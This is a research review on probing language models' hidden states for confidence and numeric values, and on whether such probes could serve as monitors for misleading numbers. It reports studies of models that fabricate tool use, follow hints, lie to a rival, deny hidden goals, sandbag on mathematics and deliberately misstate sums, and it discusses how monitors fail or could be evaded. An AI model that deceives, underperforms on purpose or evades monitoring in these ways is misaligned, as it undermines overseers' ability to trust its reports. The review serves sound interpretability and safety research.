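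Sarfati and colleagues trained their main probe to predict whether the answer would be right. It combines the layer 21 states across the prompt and most of the reasoning. The researchers also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
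| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

For the forecasting model, the probe had half the calibration error of the stated probabilities but was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true only 44% of the time. Anyone with a record of past forecasts and their outcomes could correct this overconfidence by lowering the stated probabilities, as in the second row of the ten-forecast table. The probe was trained on thousands of such labelled forecasts, while the stated probabilities were left uncorrected.

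Rescaling can remove the probe's advantage in calibration. Sarfati and colleagues tested a Qwen3-8B model trained to give calibrated confidence on competition mathematics. After rescaling, its stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), though the probe still had the highest AUROC of the measures they compared. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also reports that, after rescaling, confidence measures based on a model's output generally had a lower ECE than hidden-state probes.

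The GLM results are better evidence of extra information because the probes also had a higher AUROC. But in some responses, the model had already written its answer or probability in its reasoning, where a probe could pick it up. When these responses are excluded, the probe's lead in AUROC persisted for GLM-4.5-Air, at 0.11. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it shrank from 0.10 to 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero.

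### Influence that the reasoning doesn't show

Sarfati and colleagues then tested whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast. They took 354 questions, removed one article at a time, and averaged the stated probability over three runs of each version. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt.

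The 23% figure could be too high or too low. Sarfati and colleagues measured changes in the reasoning by how much wording two texts share, and this measure could miss a small but important change. Some of the shifts may also be due to chance. If single stated probabilities vary by 10 points from run to run, the difference between two averages of three runs varies by about 8 points even when the article has no influence.

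The model acknowledged its use of false evidence more often. When the researchers added a fabricated article, the model followed and cited it on 81.2% of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

Across both experiments, the size of the shift in a probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the size of the shift in the stated probability. The two shifts went in the same direction in 84% of cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed. So the internal reading and the stated number usually move together, even when the text between them stays the same. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong. The stated probability moved in these cases too, so comparing it across the two prompts reveals the influence without a probe.

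Much of the forecast may be determined before the model writes any reasoning. When the researchers made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. Its stated confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90.

### Separate directions for confidence and accuracy

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, March 2026) offers a geometric explanation for poor calibration. It covers Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with the most detail on the base version of Qwen. One probe used the model's internal states from prompts that only asked for an answer, and predicted how often the model got that question right over 50 attempts (R² of 0.55). Another used states from prompts that only asked for a confidence rating, and predicted the rating (R² of 0.85).

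Miao and Ungar compared the two probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has internal information about when it is likely to be wrong, but that its stated confidence is based on something else.

In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the two probes' weights are almost unrelated. Their readings could still agree if the states carry the same information in two places and each probe uses a different one. A second measure in the paper gives a less clear-cut result. Miao and Ungar took the difference between the average states for high and low confidence, and did the same for accuracy. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between these two differences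 reached 0.26.

When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, that cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that high stated confidence accompanied internal states typical of wrong answers. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest asking for the rating in a separate run.

The confidence direction affects what the model writes. Shifting Mistral 7B's internal states one way along it lowered the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 23%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 99%. No comparable intervention has shown that the model uses the accuracy direction.

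### Whether models know when they are right

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, separates confidence from correctness more directly and shows that a model's internal confidence influences what it does. The researchers gave models hard factual questions with four options and no room for written reasoning. In one part, the models could also decline to answer. The researchers built a direction from the difference between Gemma 3 27B's high-confidence and low-confidence states, then pushed its states along that direction. Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

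Linear probes trained on Gemma's state just before it answered predicted the stated confidence with an R² of 0.39 and the rescaled token probability with an R² of 0.58. Their AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right was only 0.59.

Lucky guesses make correctness harder to predict, but they can't explain a score that low. Gemma got 55% of the questions right. It would have reached the same accuracy by knowing 40% of the answers and guessing the rest. In that case, a perfect measure of which answers it knew would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.86.

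The models' own numbers weren't good guides to correctness either. The table covers four models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, token (rescaled) | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

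Rescaling Gemma's stated confidence lowered its ECE from 0.241 to 0.018, but its AUROC stayed at 0.533, barely better than guessing. (Where the paper describes how it rescaled Gemma's token probabilities, it gives their AUROC as 0.81 instead of 0.631 and doesn't explain the difference.)

In this test, Gemma's state held a good deal of information about how confident the model would appear and little about whether that confidence was justified. These results count against the idea that a model has a hidden record of whether each answer is right. However, the test used one model, and the probes read its state before it had committed to an answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes are generally better calibrated when they read a model's state after it has worked out a solution.

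Other probes do much better, but Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* why their scores can mislead. They asked two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B, factual questions and probed the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. On questions about named people, places and things, the probe for Qwen had an AUROC of 0.913 and an ECE of 0.014, compared with an ECE of 0.529 for the stated confidence.

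Xi and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question, so they could also compare right and wrong answers to the *same* question. On this comparison, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Using the probe to choose among a question's sampled answers worked about as well as taking the most common answer. Most of the probe's success came from distinguishing familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

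A probe could predict correctness by recognising an obscure topic, without detecting any sign that the model has checked its answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem also predict correctness. In Sarfati and colleagues' study, the forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% otherwise. The study's probe might therefore have responded partly to how informative the articles were.

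A language model's hidden states often indicate how likely it is to answer a given question correctly, which is useful for deciding when to look something up. They are much less informative about which of several plausible answers is correct. Xi and colleagues used a probe to estimate Qwen's chance of being correct from its hidden states, then trained Qwen to state that estimate as its confidence. On question sets not used in training, this cut the expected calibration error of the stated confidence from 0.542 to 0.113.

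### A range of values before the first digit

When the answer is a number, uncertainty can be expressed as a range. Given a series such as monthly passenger counts, a model might continue with 560 on one run and 610 on the next. Researchers usually find the range by running the model many times. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to estimate it from the hidden states at the comma before the next number. They mainly used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that writes one digit at a time, so at the comma even the number of digits isn't fixed yet.

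Their probe is a small neural network with two parts. One predicts the power of ten and the other predicts the value at that scale, so 580 becomes 10² and 5.8. For each series, they sampled 100 continuations from Llama as training targets. The probe identified the power of ten more than 90% of the time. For series with values between −1 and 1, its mean squared error in predicting Llama's average continuation was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for using the average of the series.

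To recover the spread, they trained the probe to predict quantiles, the values below which a given share of the continuations fall. For a share τ, a predicted quantile *q* and a sampled continuation *y*, the loss is

loss = the larger of τ × (*y* − *q*) and (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*)

With τ = 0.95, a prediction that is 10 too low has a loss of 9.5, while one that is 10 too high has a loss of 0.5. The total loss is smallest when 95% of the continuations lie below *q*. On artificial series, the ranges meant to contain 90% of Llama's continuations contained 90.5% to 91.3% of them. On real data such as birth and passenger numbers, the ranges contained 88.5% when the probe's training data included other series from the same collections. This fell to 82.1% for collections not in the training data, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series.

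Baeumel and colleagues found that small transformers that answer digit by digit represent little of the later digits in advance. Llama may differ because the next value in a series is usually close to the earlier ones, so the prompt already indicates its rough size. The probe could also be doing some of the forecasting itself, since it is a neural network and Piskorz and colleagues didn't intervene on the states it reads.

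These ranges describe the numbers Llama would write, which may be far from the true value. If all 100 continuations are close to 580 and the true value is 900, an accurate probe will still return a narrow range around 580.

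## Could reading internal quantities expose misleading numbers?

A probe can accurately predict the number a model would write without showing whether that number is right. To expose a misleading number, a monitoring tool has to find something in the model's hidden states that contradicts it. Such evidence may or may not exist, depending on why the number is misleading.

| Reason | Example | What the hidden states may contain |
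|---|---|---|
| Slip | The model adds 347 and 231 and writes 678 instead of 578 | The right sum, part of it, or only the two inputs |
| Guess | The model states a cosine that it can't calculate | No particular value |
| Pull from a hint | After reading an irrelevant "49", the model estimates 34 days instead of 27 | An estimate that already includes the pull |
| Deliberate misstatement | The model's records show 640 complaints, and it tells a buyer 580 | The true figure as well as the false one |

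Comparing a model's stated number with an internal reading seems most promising for catching deliberate misstatements and some slips. Guesses and hints are harder to catch because the model may not contain a better number.

### A guessed cosine and a hinted one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku dealt with cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly. In one case, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one.

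In another case, the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplying by 5 gave 4. According to the trace, it had worked backwards, using features for the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 to produce the 0.8. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is about 6% too high.

Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

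The researchers exposed the hinted answer by tracing where the 0.8 came from. They did not find a correct cosine hidden inside the model. Tracing takes much more work than reading a value with a probe, and their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In these cases, they already had a clear guess about what they would find.

Probes may be able to detect the influence of a hint with less computation. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Probes could predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would justify the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. However, such a probe doesn't recover the answer the model would have given without the hint.

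### An irrelevant number in the prompt

An irrelevant number can also pull an estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested this with 100 factual questions, each with nine possible answers. Before each question, they added a low or a high number in a sentence about a slot machine. A control version of the sentence replaced the number with a string of X's.

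High anchors raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average estimate by 20% of the range between the low and high anchors, and low anchors lowered it by 14%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's estimates moved less, by 2% up and 6% down. For a question with a correct answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49 days, shifts the size of Qwen's would be about 7 days up and 5 days down.

To find the parts of the model responsible, Owusu and colleagues compared the scores of two answers:

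*m* = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor

An anchor lowers *m*. The researchers ran the control prompt, kept a small set of the model's parts as they were, and replaced all other activations with those from the anchored prompt. They then measured how much of the drop in *m* the preserved parts prevented, with 1 as a perfect score. For high anchors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the score, averaged over set sizes, was 0.97 when they preserved individual connections between components and 0.63 when they preserved whole components.

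The anchoring effect therefore seems to pass through particular connections, and no single component stands out as the one to monitor. The most important connections also differed between the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model, so a monitor built for one version might not work on the other.

A probe applied after the anchor will probably read the model's shifted estimate. Sarfati and colleagues saw something similar with forecasts, where a probe's reading usually moved with the stated probability. A user who suspects that a number in the prompt has influenced the answer can remove the number and ask again, which is a simpler test and doesn't require access to hidden states.

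### The argument for monitoring

The argument is strongest for a model that holds one number and deliberately reports another. A monitor that compares the two needs all of the following to be true:

1. The model holds a definite value when it answers.
2. The probe reads that value precisely enough.
3. The reading stays accurate when the model's output is misleading.
4. A mismatch means that the number is misleading, and isn't just due to rounding or a probe that has picked up another quantity.
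5. The alarms are right often enough to be worth acting on.

### Is there a definite value?

A model can talk as if it had chosen a number earlier when it hadn't. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked which one they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

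The models couldn't have been reporting an earlier choice. Every run had the same text up to "DONE", so the model was in the same state each time, and that state couldn't contain a choice that differed between runs. The models can, however, retain a secret number if the prompt supplies one. When it stated that the secret choice was option 8, they later assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

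Estimates have a related problem, because a model may assign probability to several values. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a question about an uncertain value could call for a belief, a set of probabilities, an expected value or a best guess. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to 40 and a 40% chance to 100. Its best guess is 40, but its expected value is 64. If the model states 40 and a probe returns 64, the mismatch doesn't mean the model is hiding anything.

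The clearest evidence of definite but unwritten values in large models comes from *Reading Between the Dots*. For sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the researchers tried to recover both numbers from the hidden states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 at the filler tokens, such as dots, that stood in for written reasoning. They did this without training a probe or using the correct values:

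1. They applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers, which gave a score for each possible token.
2. They subtracted each token's average score across examples, to remove tokens that always score highly.
3. They added up what remained over all the filler positions and layers.
4. They gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a Claude model, which guessed the hidden numbers.

For questions the models answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6's top two guesses were the two hidden numbers 82% of the time for DeepSeek V3 and 90% for Kimi K2. Taking the two highest-scoring numbers worked 35% and 74% of the time. Sonnet did better because it could also use words in the list, such as the names of elements. Given only the numbers, its accuracy for DeepSeek V3 fell to 36%.

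The hidden values also influenced the answers. In simpler questions that required adding a given number to one remembered fact, the researchers copied DeepSeek V3's activations at 100 dots from one question into another. This raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens for the second.

However, when the models added two remembered numbers incorrectly, the correct total was usually missing from their internal states, so a monitor could not compare it with the stated number. The monitor could add the two recovered numbers itself, but that would check the model's arithmetic rather than reveal an answer the model already had.

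The sums may seem to be missing partly because of the tool used to look for them. Wen and colleagues found that linear probes could recover column sums and carries more than 80% of the time from about layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, while the logit lens revealed little before layer 30. The logit lens can only detect a value that is already in a form the model could output, so it may miss a sum that is stored differently.

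### Can a probe read it precisely enough?

The most direct evidence on slips comes from Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They selected 800 three-digit additions, about half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong. They trained some probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and others to predict the first digit of the correct sum. In the last layers, the best probes of each kind were more than 90% accurate. The two digits differed in about half the cases, so a single piece of information couldn't explain both results.

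Sun and colleagues also trained detectors to predict whether the answer was wrong. Most were more than 90% accurate, and they still reached about 85% on word problems where the model wrote each step as an equation. When the steps were in ordinary prose, the best detector was 72% accurate.

The probes might have been doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues argue against this because other probes could read both inputs by layer 5, while the correct sum became readable only in much later layers. This is some evidence, but a probe trained on only 560 examples might be unable to add from scratch but still able to finish a calculation the model had mostly done. Sun and colleagues think it most plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

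The detectors may also have learned to recognise difficult sums. Nearly all of the model's wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, but only 16% had the wrong units digit, so the sums may often have involved a carry into the hundreds. Comparing right and wrong answers on sums with similar carries would test whether the detectors are responding to difficulty.

Detecting errors was also much easier than correcting them. When Sun and colleagues asked the model to redo 178 steps that a detector had correctly flagged as wrong, the model fixed at most 11.8% of them.

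A monitor for larger quantities also has to be precise. Suppose a model knows that a company's sales were 100 million but reports 110 million. Yuchi and colleagues' probe for Mistral 7B had a median error of 19% on scientific papers. With that error, at least half of its readings would be off by more than the 10% misstatement, so a gap of 10 million between the reading and the reported number would be normal even for an honest report.

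If the probe's errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, an alarm that goes off for 5% of honestly stated numbers would catch only about 10% of these overstatements. It would catch 90% only if the stated numbers were about 2.1 times the true ones. With the 2.3% median error from simple template sentences, the same alarm would catch about 88% of numbers overstated by 10%. Both error rates are for numbers written in the text, and numbers the model doesn't state are probably harder to read.

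### Does the reading hold up when the model misleads?

Researchers usually train probes on honest text, where the true value and the value the model is about to write are the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly such probes can fail. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

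Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked almost every case backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000, so the true value was still readable. The ally-only probe had followed the answer the game called for, which is the same as the truth when the model talks to the ally.

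Testing a probe on additional honest examples doesn't reveal this problem. For one version of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfect on conversations with the ally, but their AUROCs on conversations with the rival were 0.080 and 0.986.

The same thing could happen with the sales figures. A probe trained on honest reports might learn to read the number the model is about to write. If the model then overstated sales, the probe would also return 110 million, and the monitor would detect no mismatch. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) supports this concern. When a model was told to lie, the logit lens showed possible lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in its intermediate and late layers before it began its answer.

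Training a probe on both honest and false reports should help, but Jayabahu's result is a best case. The probe trained on both had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have decoded a copy of it. In a version where the model had to infer the value, the same kind of probe reached only 0.87 and 0.96 in two tests of Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the models lied reliably.

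### Mismatches with innocent causes

An accurate reading can differ from an honest answer. If a model represents 617 internally and writes "about 600", the two numbers differ by about 3%, but the answer doesn't mislead anyone. A probe may also pick up the wrong quantity. When the method in *Reading Between the Dots* failed to recover a hidden number, it usually returned another number from the same calculation or one that was off by one. If a model adds 77 and 35 and correctly answers 112, a monitor that returns 35 would raise a false alarm.

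A model can also give a false answer by chance, because programs often pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Shkolnikov showed the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether there were more than five. The models sometimes answered "no" even when they gave "yes" a higher score. The sampling settings usually ruled out the less likely answer. Where a false answer remained possible, about one answer in five was false. Comparing the scores of the two answers would identify these cases without a probe.

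Even if a model prefers a false answer, a monitor can't tell from the mismatch whether the model is trying to mislead. Shkolnikov tested this by changing what the listener knew. In a fictional scenario, a trading system had used inside information, and its manager asked whether it had received any. The preference for hiding this was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen when the manager didn't already know. The effect depended heavily on the wording, and for negatively worded questions it fell to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen. A similar test could work for numbers, for example by checking whether a model still overstates sales to a buyer who has seen the accounts.

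### Detecting the lie instead of the number

Another approach is to look for signs that the model is saying something it believes to be false, without trying to recover the true value. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained such a falsehood. To check an answer, they typically add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

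Probing works on much larger models than most research on numbers has covered. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested AI agents that had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, their best probe for Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the secret steps than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript.

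They also tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For five of them, the probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.90 or higher. The probes did worst, at 0.63, on the version trained to underperform at mathematics, which is the one most closely related to numbers. Even for that version, the probes judged its denials that it had a hidden goal, not its wrong answers to mathematics problems.

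Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not have believed it had the goal. When the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving raise the same concern about other models used to test lie detectors. If a model doesn't believe its statement is false, a probe for beliefs shouldn't flag the statement.

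The result can also depend on who the model is talking to. One of the eight models secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users, so an audit that used only free accounts would have found almost nothing. The false-alarm rate was 2% in both cases.

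### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a model writes 10,000 numbers, of which 1% are misleading. A monitor that catches 90% of the misleading numbers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others would produce

true alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

Only 15% of the alarms would be right. The table shows how much this depends on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
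|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A rate of 1% is realistic for some kinds of error. When Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B 319,972 additions, it got 1.04% of them wrong. But they tested their detectors on sets where about half of the answers were wrong. On such a set, the monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would look far better, because about 95% of its alarms would be right.

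A monitor whose alarms are right 15% of the time could still help people decide what to check. Checking all 585 alarms would find 90 of the 100 misleading numbers, while checking 585 numbers at random would find about 6. But the alarms would be a poor basis for accusing a model of lying or automatically blocking its answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms may be a problem for real deployments of their probes.

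### Cheaper signals

A monitor also has to do better than methods that don't need hidden states. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion weights that runs through its layers four times for each token. Using the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic questions, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

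Much of that advantage may come from recognising difficult questions. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about each question did about as well as the hidden states. The probe also detected something beyond difficulty, because it scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 74% of the time. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe. Once Kirin had several finished answers to compare, the probe added no measurable information beyond how well those answers agreed.

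Simple signals also did well in the hidden-goal tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared how likely each model was to admit to lying with how likely it was to deny it. This gave a median AUROC of 0.913, versus 0.908 for their most complex probe.

Asking the same question several times may therefore be enough to expose slips and guesses. It is less likely to expose a deliberate misstatement, because a model overstating sales could report 110 million every time. Reading hidden states could be most useful for deliberate misstatements, but there is little evidence on such cases.

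### An experiment that is still missing

No published study seems to have tested whether a probe can recover the true magnitude while a model knowingly reports a different one. In one case from *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini worked out that 385 + 898 is 1,283 and then deliberately chose 1,265, but this was clear from its written reasoning, without reading its hidden states.

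To test this directly, researchers could give a model a company's accounts and reward it for telling a buyer that sales were 2%, 10% or 50% higher than they were. They would train the probe on both honest and false reports, then test it on new companies and new wording. Some of the true figures should require a calculation, so that the probe can't just read them from the prompt. The test should also include honest rounding and ordinary mistakes, to see whether the monitor can tell these from deliberate overstatement. It should cover models trained to avoid detection too, since they may learn to represent the true figure in ways that the probe misses.
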